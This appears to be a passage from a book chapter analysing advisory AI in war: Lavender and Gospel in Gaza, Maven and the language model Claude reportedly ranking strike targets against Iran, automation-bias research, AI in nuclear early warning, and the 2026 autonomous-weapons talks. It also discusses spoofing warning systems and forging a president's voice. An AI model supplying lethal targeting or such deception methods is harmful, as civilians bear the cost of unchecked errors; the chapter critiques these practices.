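The chapter's main case is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It relies on two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to bomb. *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and that another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

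According to these officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists clues that such a machine could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a target.

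| Reported figure | What it describes | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 targets a year to 100 a day | The army's AI-based targeting in the war of May 2021 | Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, on the record |
| 37,000 people marked | Lavender at its peak | Anonymous officers |
| About 10% errors | A random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets | Anonymous officers |
| 20 seconds per person | One officer's check of Lavender's choices | The same officer, anonymously |

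The figures describe different systems and different years, so multiplying them would not give the number of people killed by mistake.

The first figure is the best documented, although Amoroso and colleagues wrongly attribute it to undisclosed sources. Kochavi said that "there were times" when the army created 50 targets a year in Gaza, which is easy to misread as the most it could manage without the new system. +972 Magazine reports that Israel struck more than 5,000 targets there in 51 days in 2014, so the maximum must have been higher.

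The error rate applies, at best, to the threshold in use when intelligence staff checked the sample. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders demanded more targets, and that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it didn't have enough. At times the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The error rate on those days was probably above 10%, but there is no public figure.

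The 20 seconds look even worse given that B. used them to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman must be a mistake, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. B. also said that the most common mistake came from a militant giving his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice cannot catch that mistake, however long the officer listens.

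The checks did not have to be rushed, either. The army usually bombed these men at home at night. Officers had to act quickly once a man came home, but they could have established days earlier whether he was a militant and whether he still had the phone. One officer defended the practice by saying that an army does not want to spend staff time on junior militants, but a commander could have set different priorities.

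Analysts also had an incentive to approve targets. A member of the targeting division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", so an analyst who rejected half the list would have looked unproductive.

B. made a serious argument for the machine that resembles Arkin's. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, a remark a critic could quote against him.

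The Israeli military rejects this account. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence in a statement that the Guardian published in full, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

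The denial is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture by an Israeli colonel. The colonel described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He also said that humans made the final decisions. The dispute over checking targets is harder to settle. Both sides may be partly right, because units under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires.

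The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. They date the permission to rely on Lavender to about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. It nevertheless judges that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

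Much of the killing also followed from rules that people wrote, so bombs would still have hit houses full of families even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* drew on officers who knew the orders, and found that commanders had widened the range of targets and raised the number of civilians that each strike could endanger. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks.

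Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice breaks the duty of precaution. This follows if the officers are telling the truth, because the army skipped a check it could have made. They also argue that a known 10% error rate makes it virtually certain that an army will attack people it may not lawfully attack, which breaches distinction and proportionality and may be a war crime. This argument is weaker, because an army also knows that some strikes in a long artillery campaign will go wrong, and that knowledge does not by itself make the strikes unlawful. The error rate counts against the army mainly because it did not check for errors.

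### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has since used advisory AI on a larger scale. Project Maven began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence reports, and recommends targets and ways to strike them to commanders. Its main contractor is Palantir, an American data company.

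American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that during the planning, Maven and Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (summarised in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). The sources also said that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

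*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000 targets, while *The AI War on Iran* (Democracy Now!, 2026) gives the administration's figure of 11,000. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At twelve hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar was advertising his product and talking about planning, so other people may have spent longer on review. The Pentagon has declined to comment on how Maven performed.

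The worst known error of the war killed more than 165 people at a primary school in Minab, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit the school, and people familiar with the inquiry blamed outdated coordinates. Public satellite images show that the building had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017. In late March the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a part.

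The inquiry's preliminary findings concern old data and do not establish that any software recommended the school. The case still shows why checking matters, because someone with a recent photograph and a few minutes could have noticed the wall between the two sites and the bright murals, which a person approving a list of coordinates could not have seen. A former Pentagon official said that the administration had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian casualties.

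### Why people defer to a machine, and when they don't

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. An operator may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow a recommendation that is wrong. Amoroso and colleagues offer several explanations for the second, which is the main danger with target lists:

- A first suggestion acts as an anchor, so later judgements stay close to it.
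- The list is in front of the operator, while the reasons for doubting it take effort to find. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to treat what they can see as all there is.
- Junior staff copy the habits of superiors who accept the machine's advice.
- An operator who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, but one who approves a bad target can blame the software.

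The last explanation needs no bias at all, because approving the target may simply be the safer choice for the operator's career.

A 1999 experiment shows both kinds of mistake. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those with a generally reliable aid, which did not alert them to those events, responded correctly to only 59%. When the aid recommended an action that conflicted with accurate gauges, students took it about 65% of the time.

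Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger study with a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

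People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right followed the algorithm 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

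These numbers measure reliance on advice, which is a bias only when it is unwarranted, since switching to a correct answer is sensible. The study may also underestimate the problem in targeting, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The researchers expected soldiers to do much the same on such a simple task, but they recommended studying people who work in national security.

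The best-known evidence on soldiers comes from the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs of a British and an American aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace them to the US Army's habits as well as to faulty software. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time. Training was mostly rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. L3 control failed in some of the 2003 incidents, when the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on an aircraft that the software had misidentified.

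The software mistook the British aircraft, a Tornado, for a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is three times as long as B. spent on each person in Gaza, but their training had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

The US Navy treats a similar air-defence system, Aegis, with more scepticism. Several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment might be faulty. Yet the crew of the USS Vincennes would have done better to trust Aegis in 1988, when they shot down the Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

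Horowitz and Kahn found a milder form of this distrust among the people who knew least about AI. So an army has to teach operators to doubt the machine when it is likely to be wrong. This is much harder than teaching them to doubt everything, which would not solve the problem.

### What real control would require

Amoroso and colleagues adapt a requirement from the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. The people who use advisory AI must be in a position to do four things:

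- check whether the software has interpreted its data correctly
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its advice
- foresee the likely effects of acting on that advice
- filter out what they should not follow

B. said he could do none of these for the people Lavender marked. The authors propose three remedies and want states to write them into a treaty or, failing that, into national military manuals.

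**Interface design.** Screens should present results in a form people can interpret, slow down the most serious decisions, and warn operators who may be relying too heavily on the machine. Experience in other fields is mixed. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts to keep drivers attentive, but drivers could easily ignore them, and four months later the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. Too many warnings can also do harm. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, a flurry of alarms made it very hard for the pilots to understand that the aircraft had stalled. A forced delay seems more promising than another warning because operators cannot click past a delay.

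Everyone from the designer to the commander should know who is responsible for what. This would help investigators after a bad strike, but it could make automation bias worse if the operator still suffers for overruling the software. To prevent this, an army would have to make approving a bad target harm a career at least as much as rejecting a good one, and stop judging analysts by how many targets they list.

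Training should teach operators how the software fails as well as how to use it. Horowitz and Kahn's results give this some support, since people with the most background in AI relied on it least. But the researchers did not train anyone in AI, and people who know a lot about it probably differ from others in further ways. Reliance was highest among people with a modest background, so a two-day course might make a wary novice overconfident. Practice at the task itself, with false targets mixed in, looks like a better use of the time.

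Nobody appears to have tested the three remedies together on soldiers who select real targets. The remedies also do little about the cause of induced scarcity, because a commander can buy an excellent interface, train everyone well and still ask for 1,000 targets by morning. The authors recognize this and want states to restrain the race to fight at the speed of AI, but they do not say how.

A simple method would be to cap the number of targets one person may approve in a shift. If a proper check takes an hour, an analyst who works ten hours can approve ten targets, and an army that wants 100 a day needs ten analysts. The software already records the time of each approval, so the army's inspectors could see whether anyone had broken the rule. Commanders would need an exception for targets such as rocket launchers about to fire, but not for a man who sleeps at the same address every night.

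### Could advisory AI protect civilians?

Supporters argue that software can compare more sources than any analyst could, and so help armies hit the right target and spare the people nearby. The Israeli military says Gospel lets it cause great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to noncombatants. RUSI, though critical of how Israel used its systems, agrees that AI could refine targeting.

The argument is plausible. At Minab, a program that compared every set of coordinates with recent satellite images might have flagged the school before anyone launched a missile. It could check thousands of targets overnight, and its errors would usually delay a strike rather than kill civilians. Armies could use AI this way and still accept everything Tamburrini and his colleagues say about human control.

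So far, armies have mostly advertised the ability to find more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who say that the point of the systems reported in Gaza is "target expansion, not refinement". Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, though this does not prove that Maven was to blame, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But the rise does mean that those who say the software saves lives should have to show that it does.

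To meet that burden, they would have to count total deaths, not just deaths per strike, because software that makes each strike less deadly may also lead to many more strikes. The extra strikes might still be justified if they ended a war sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first 1,000 targets, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

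## AI in nuclear early warning

A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in half an hour or less, and the president would have only a few minutes of that time to decide how to respond. A commander who wants 1,000 targets by morning can settle for fewer, but the president cannot extend this deadline. Several governments are interested in AI that would help interpret data from early-warning sensors. Tamburrini doubts that such AI would give leaders more time to think, and a mistake in early warning could kill far more people than any error by Lavender or Maven.

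### From the satellite to the president

By some estimates, the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network has more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space (Institute for Security and Technology, *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems*, 2025). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, traced a warning through the network minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), the source of the times below.

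| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and alerts several command centres at once |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options |
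| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with codes, and launch crews verify the order |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Blair estimates that an American president would have about seven minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons under attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, while a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a figure of up to twelve. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast could leave less time than any of these estimates.

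The deadline comes from policy as well as physics, because the United States wants to be able to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing only at minute 35, after the first explosions. A president willing to lose the silos could therefore wait, provided that someone with authority survived to give the order. In a critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

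### Would AI save any time?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the government until 2021, wanted AI to help with early warning but not to authorise a launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, recommended using AI to detect launches and combine data from several sensors. This would help staff confirm what one sensor had detected, and might eliminate some false detections.

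The endnote with this recommendation does not mention speed, but in a 2022 lecture Tamburrini included faster processing and more time for decision-makers in the Commission's case. Other supporters hope for both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, where more decision time was a key objective. TWZ's *How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials see important roles for AI in nuclear command, where it could speed up decision-making. Faster decision-making would not necessarily give decision-makers more time.

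Tamburrini's reply starts from the fact that a system with an excellent average record will still make mistakes. One false detection could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike, so people must check what the software reports. This takes longer if they cannot see how it reached its conclusion, and the delay may use up the time that the software saved:

*time gained = old processing time − new processing time − added checking time*

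The result can be positive or negative, as these invented figures show:

| Case | Old processing | New processing | Added checking | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff compare the alarm with another sensor's display | 3 min | 1 min | 30 sec | 1 min 30 sec |
| Staff try to work out why the software raised the alarm | 3 min | 1 min | 4 min | −2 min |

Officers already check alarms from ordinary satellites and radars, so only additional checks reduce the time that AI saves. If officers would treat an AI's alarm in the same way, leaders gain all the time the software saves. Some checks can also run while aides are still trying to reach the president. Tamburrini is right to claim only that checking "may offset" the gain, but he does not estimate how long existing checks take in either his 2023 chapter or the 2026 chapter he wrote with Amoroso and Mauri.

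Blair's timeline also suggests a limit on how much time faster analysis could save. The satellite detects the launch at minute 1 and the warning teams report at minute 4, so even instant analysis would save at most three minutes at that stage. Saving all three would be valuable, since it would at least double Lewis's estimate of the president's time. But radars cannot detect the missiles until about minute 10, however fast the software is, so the president would hear about a possible attack sooner without getting radar confirmation any earlier.

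Participants at the Federation's workshop also noted that nobody had compared AI with other ways of gaining time, such as a change in doctrine. Some feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time. The participants still considered early warning one of the less risky uses of AI, because the programs the United States already uses to merge warning data mostly follow human-written rules. Tamburrini objects mainly to neural networks, so he and the participants disagree less than they appear to.

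### Why a single alarm is probably false

A calculation with invented figures shows why alarms must be checked. Suppose a program scans the satellite data once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. If it wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 100,000 scans, it produces about five false alarms a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the program would be sure to detect it. Only about 1 in 53,000 alarms would then be real.

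If the program made a tenth as many errors, it would raise a false alarm about every two years, but still only about one alarm in 5,300 would be real. Tamburrini is therefore right that high accuracy does not remove the need for checks. But fewer false alarms would give tired officers fewer chances to make a terrible mistake, so the Commission has a good reason to want better software.

A second sensor changes the result much more. If it has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, both will be wrong in the same minute about once in 19,000 years. When both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real is about two in three.

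This depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also affects the second, such as a fault in shared software. Both would then raise a false alarm together about every 190 years, and only about 1 in 54 joint alarms would be real. AI could therefore make the Commission's plan to combine sensors either safer or more dangerous. A program that compares two separately processed signals uses their independence, but a single network that combines all the raw data into one assessment may destroy it.

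An alarm is also more likely to be real during a political crisis. If the chance of an attack during one week of a crisis were 1 in 100, about one in eleven alarms from the original program would be real. An alarm would still probably be false, but a president could hardly ignore it.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got onto the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that early-warning radars and satellites showed no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when the satellite data failed to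 confirm any missiles.

During one alarm in this period, a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned from a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

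The June alarm came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to test the line. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a blog on nuclear arms, reconstructs what followed from declassified documents:

- **2:25 a.m.** A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200.
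- **2:27.** Its duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines.
- **2:28.** NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack.
- **2:39.** The Pentagon called a conference. One display there showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- **2:49.** A duty officer escalated the matter to a conference for senior commanders, although a Senate report found that every command post already thought the data false.
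- **2:51.** An airborne command post took off in the Pacific.
- **2:58.** Strategic Air Command ended its alert.

NORAD had an answer within three minutes, but the alert lasted 33. Most of the delay came from people following procedures rather than from difficulty understanding the machine. Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

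Defence secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. People did stop both alarms, but they also launched aircraft in response to numbers that their own sensors contradicted. To the other side, such launches could look like preparations for an attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm.

The sensor data were correct in both years, and the errors arose between the sensors and the screens. A program that compared each screen with the raw sensor data could have detected the mismatch in seconds, which supports the Commission's proposal. But if an AI system had produced the false picture, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system arrived at it. The blog raises this possibility, which is perhaps the best illustration of Tamburrini's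 worry about opaque software.

### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer falsely reported one missile launch, then four more. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, sunlight had probably reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana and into the infrared sensors of a Soviet satellite. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite could line up in a way that made this possible.

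Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also doubted the new satellites, and the more trusted ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts.

Tamburrini writes that Petrov's conclusion saved humanity from nuclear war, which is probably an overstatement. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's centre and any decision to act, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own territory, so a satellite alarm alone would not have led to a launch. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command to prepare its forces, which Chatham House suggests Petrov may have prevented. That command would still have been dangerous during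 such a tense autumn, and Petrov did not know what his superiors would do.

His reasoning was also less reliable than its fame suggests. The screens showed about 2,200 missiles in one American false alarm and 2,020 in another, so an officer who expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles might have believed them. Independent sensors exposed both errors. The Soviet Union apparently drew a similar lesson, because the following year it began using another satellite that watched the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once.

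### Scarce data and common sense

Tamburrini argues that engineers have too few examples of nuclear launches to train a neural network well. This is only partly true, because satellites can observe missile tests and satellite launches, and they constantly record things that are not missiles. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia already had more than 15 years' experience with natural phenomena that could confuse its sensors. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about signals from real physical events, and judged fewer than 100 of the events potentially threatening.

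Nobody has data from a massed nuclear attack. Engineers would have to simulate one, and the software would learn to recognise the attack they had imagined. An enemy might attack differently, or deliberately create misleading signals, like the altered images that make a classifier label a bus as an ostrich.

His 2023 remark that AI lacks common sense is out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) describes a shift from narrow programs to flexible systems that plan and reason, and AI has improved a great deal since. A current language model can easily explain why launching only five missiles would be a strange way to start a war, though its training data probably includes accounts of the Petrov incident.

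That does not make such a model a safe judge of an attack. A program that classifies infrared signals does not consider an enemy's motives, so an army would need to add a reasoning model, which it could never test in a real nuclear attack. The better objection to relying on AI is now the lack of evidence about rare and unfamiliar cases, which is also a problem for human judgement.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to generate arguments that an apparent attack is not real. It cites the physicist Richard Garwin's concern that the warning system leaves leaders only "to endorse the claim of the sensors". A program that looked for innocent explanations would give them alternatives to weigh against that claim. The program might also lead a president to ignore a real attack, but surviving submarines could still retaliate later, whereas nobody could recall missiles fired by mistake.

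### Striking back at an attack that never came

Suppose a warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and the president fires back, but the alarm is false. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. No attack occurred, so the president has started a nuclear war while sincerely believing that the other side started it. Amoroso and colleagues call this "putative" self-defence and note that legal scholars have written little about it, mostly in connection with cyberattacks.

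On a strict view, only a real attack gives a state the right to strike back. An honest mistake may reduce the blame, but the strike is still unlawful. On a more lenient view, a state needs only an honest and reasonable belief that it is under attack, much as a court may acquit someone who shot a man holding a realistic toy gun. The lenient view is awkward between states because the country struck by mistake is under a real attack and may defend itself, so both countries could claim to be using force lawfully.

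AI affects whether a government's belief that it is under attack is reasonable. If only one in 53,000 of a program's alarms is real, a government that launches missiles on a single alarm, without consulting a second sensor, can hardly call its belief reasonable. The lenient view would therefore make careful checking a condition of lawful self-defence. The strict view would not excuse a mistake even after careful checking, but checking would still be the best way to avoid one. Amoroso and colleagues also want leaders to have time to consider whether a nuclear response would be necessary and proportionate.

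Even if an attack were real, it would be unclear whether a nuclear response was lawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. Amoroso and colleagues read the opinion as making an exception for extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake, but the court said it could not reach a definite conclusion about that case.

A court is unlikely to hear these legal questions after a nuclear war, so the law matters more beforehand, when officers and lawyers write launch procedures. A rule of waiting for the first explosions before launching, as the Soviet Union planned to do, would nearly eliminate the risk of retaliating over a false alarm, though a government could still blame the wrong country for a real attack.

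### Cyberattacks and forged leaders

Hackers could also deliberately cause a false alarm. The senators who investigated the 1980 incidents already worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the warning system until nobody trusted it. Staff might then dismiss warnings of a real attack.

Tamburrini's 2023 account of AI in hacking needs updating. He quoted a 2021 book that reported no known public case of machine learning directly attacking a system, and described hacking as slow work that still depended on human skill. By late 2026, AI can find serious flaws in widely used software, which makes much of that work faster and cheaper. Many American command systems are old, which may offer some protection, but modernisation will give attackers more software to search for flaws.

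The systems around the nuclear core may be easier targets than the core itself. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point to satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might disable one to hinder an enemy's army, and the enemy might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to attacks on warning systems, and a senior official said a cyberattack could qualify if its physical effects were severe enough. NTI (2025) expects AI to increase confidence in warnings but also sees new risks, particularly from attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security.

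Tamburrini also fears that deepfakes (realistic forged videos or recordings) will make the leaders of nuclear powers seem irrational and so weaken deterrence. This seems less likely, because rival governments have many other ways to judge a leader and can see that the missiles still exist. A forgery that arrived in the few minutes after an alarm would be more dangerous, and convincing copies of a voice are now cheap to make.

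Someone using a clone of the president's voice could not order a launch with it alone, because the Pentagon would ask for the codes. The president might be easier to deceive. Blair notes that the head of Strategic Command may first contact the president through an irregular channel, such as a call to a mobile phone. A forged call could seem to confirm a false alarm. The president could guard against this by hanging up and calling back on a secure line, but that would use up some of the few minutes available.

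## What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In 2026, after twelve years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), governments agreed on their most detailed text so far, but they did not agree on whether to turn it into law.

### How one state can block a rule

The CCW is a framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. To regulate autonomous weapons, the 128 parties would have to adopt a new protocol by consensus, so any one of them could block it.

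A state can object at any stage. An expert group must agree on a text before it can recommend one. A review conference, held every five years, must then agree on its rules of procedure before it can agree on what to do with the text. At the conference of November 2026, Russian objections to those rules forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The parties did not get to their review of the existing protocols.

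A state can have reason to block a protocol even if it could decline to join it. If every major power let the protocol through, the weapons it prohibits would be much harder to defend in public, and other governments might come to treat its rules as binding on everyone.

Consensus also has the advantage that the states that build the weapons have accepted any resulting agreement. In 1995, CCW states agreed to ban blinding lasers before they had become common on the battlefield. But no major power wanted those lasers as badly as several now want autonomous weapons.

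### From 2014 to 2023

The talks began informally in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding requirement of meaningful human control over the critical functions. In 2019 the parties instead endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini remark that the consensus goes no further. Both a general who approves a nine-hour search by a Harpy and an operator who picks every target could claim to satisfy this principle.

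The review conference of December 2021 failed to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking what most parties wanted. An American proposal for a non-binding code of conduct also got little support, and the conference ended by scheduling ten more days of talks.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more useful task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by 2026. The elements are in effect draft provisions. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines could work on the same draft because the type of instrument was left open.

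### The September text

The group met formally for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock on the last day of the session.

The definition resembles the American one. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the previous December's draft, described a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood the final wording, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

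He said that a system's capabilities matter, rather than its intended purpose. The South Korean border sentry would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while its crew approves every shot, because it has a mode that lets it fire on its own.

He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is used to exclude some weapons from the definition. It means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew almost the same line for the Brimstone missile, between firing a salvo at one known column of tanks and having the missiles search an area marked on a map. The chair's reading would settle many borderline cases, but governments may dispute it later because it is only a statement in the record, not part of the adopted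 paragraph.

States agreed in the report that "control and human judgment" is needed to uphold the law of armed conflict when they use these weapons. At a meeting four days later, Italy's delegate added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

The new phrase is as vague as "meaningful human control" was, and the word "indirectly" could be read very broadly. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also held that a weapon may act alone within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander who gives a Harpy an area and a flight time has done everything the text requires. Austria, which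 also joined the consensus, told the same meeting that people must always remain in control.

Several provisions disappeared in the last days. Human Rights Watch lists these:

- the reference to ethical considerations
- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the references to the design and development of the weapons
- all international law other than humanitarian law

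Brazil complained that the group had also weakened the prohibitions, especially the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In an August working paper, the Red Cross had singled out that prohibition as one to keep (ICRC, 2026). A milder requirement survived in the measures for reducing risk, which, according to in den Bosch, are based on the idea that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

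Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. The United States wanted flexibility, including on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria said only that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Weakening the ban on unpredictable effects changes little in law, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Panama stated that nobody may read the elements as weakening existing duties. Losing design and development is worse, because rules on use can't make up for information the weapon doesn't give its operator. If engineers design a screen that shows only a radar signal, the operator won't see on it that there is a school next to the target.

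The narrower scope excludes human rights law, which governs policing. The text therefore doesn't address police use of autonomous weapons, where Christof Heyns's argument about dignity was strongest.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

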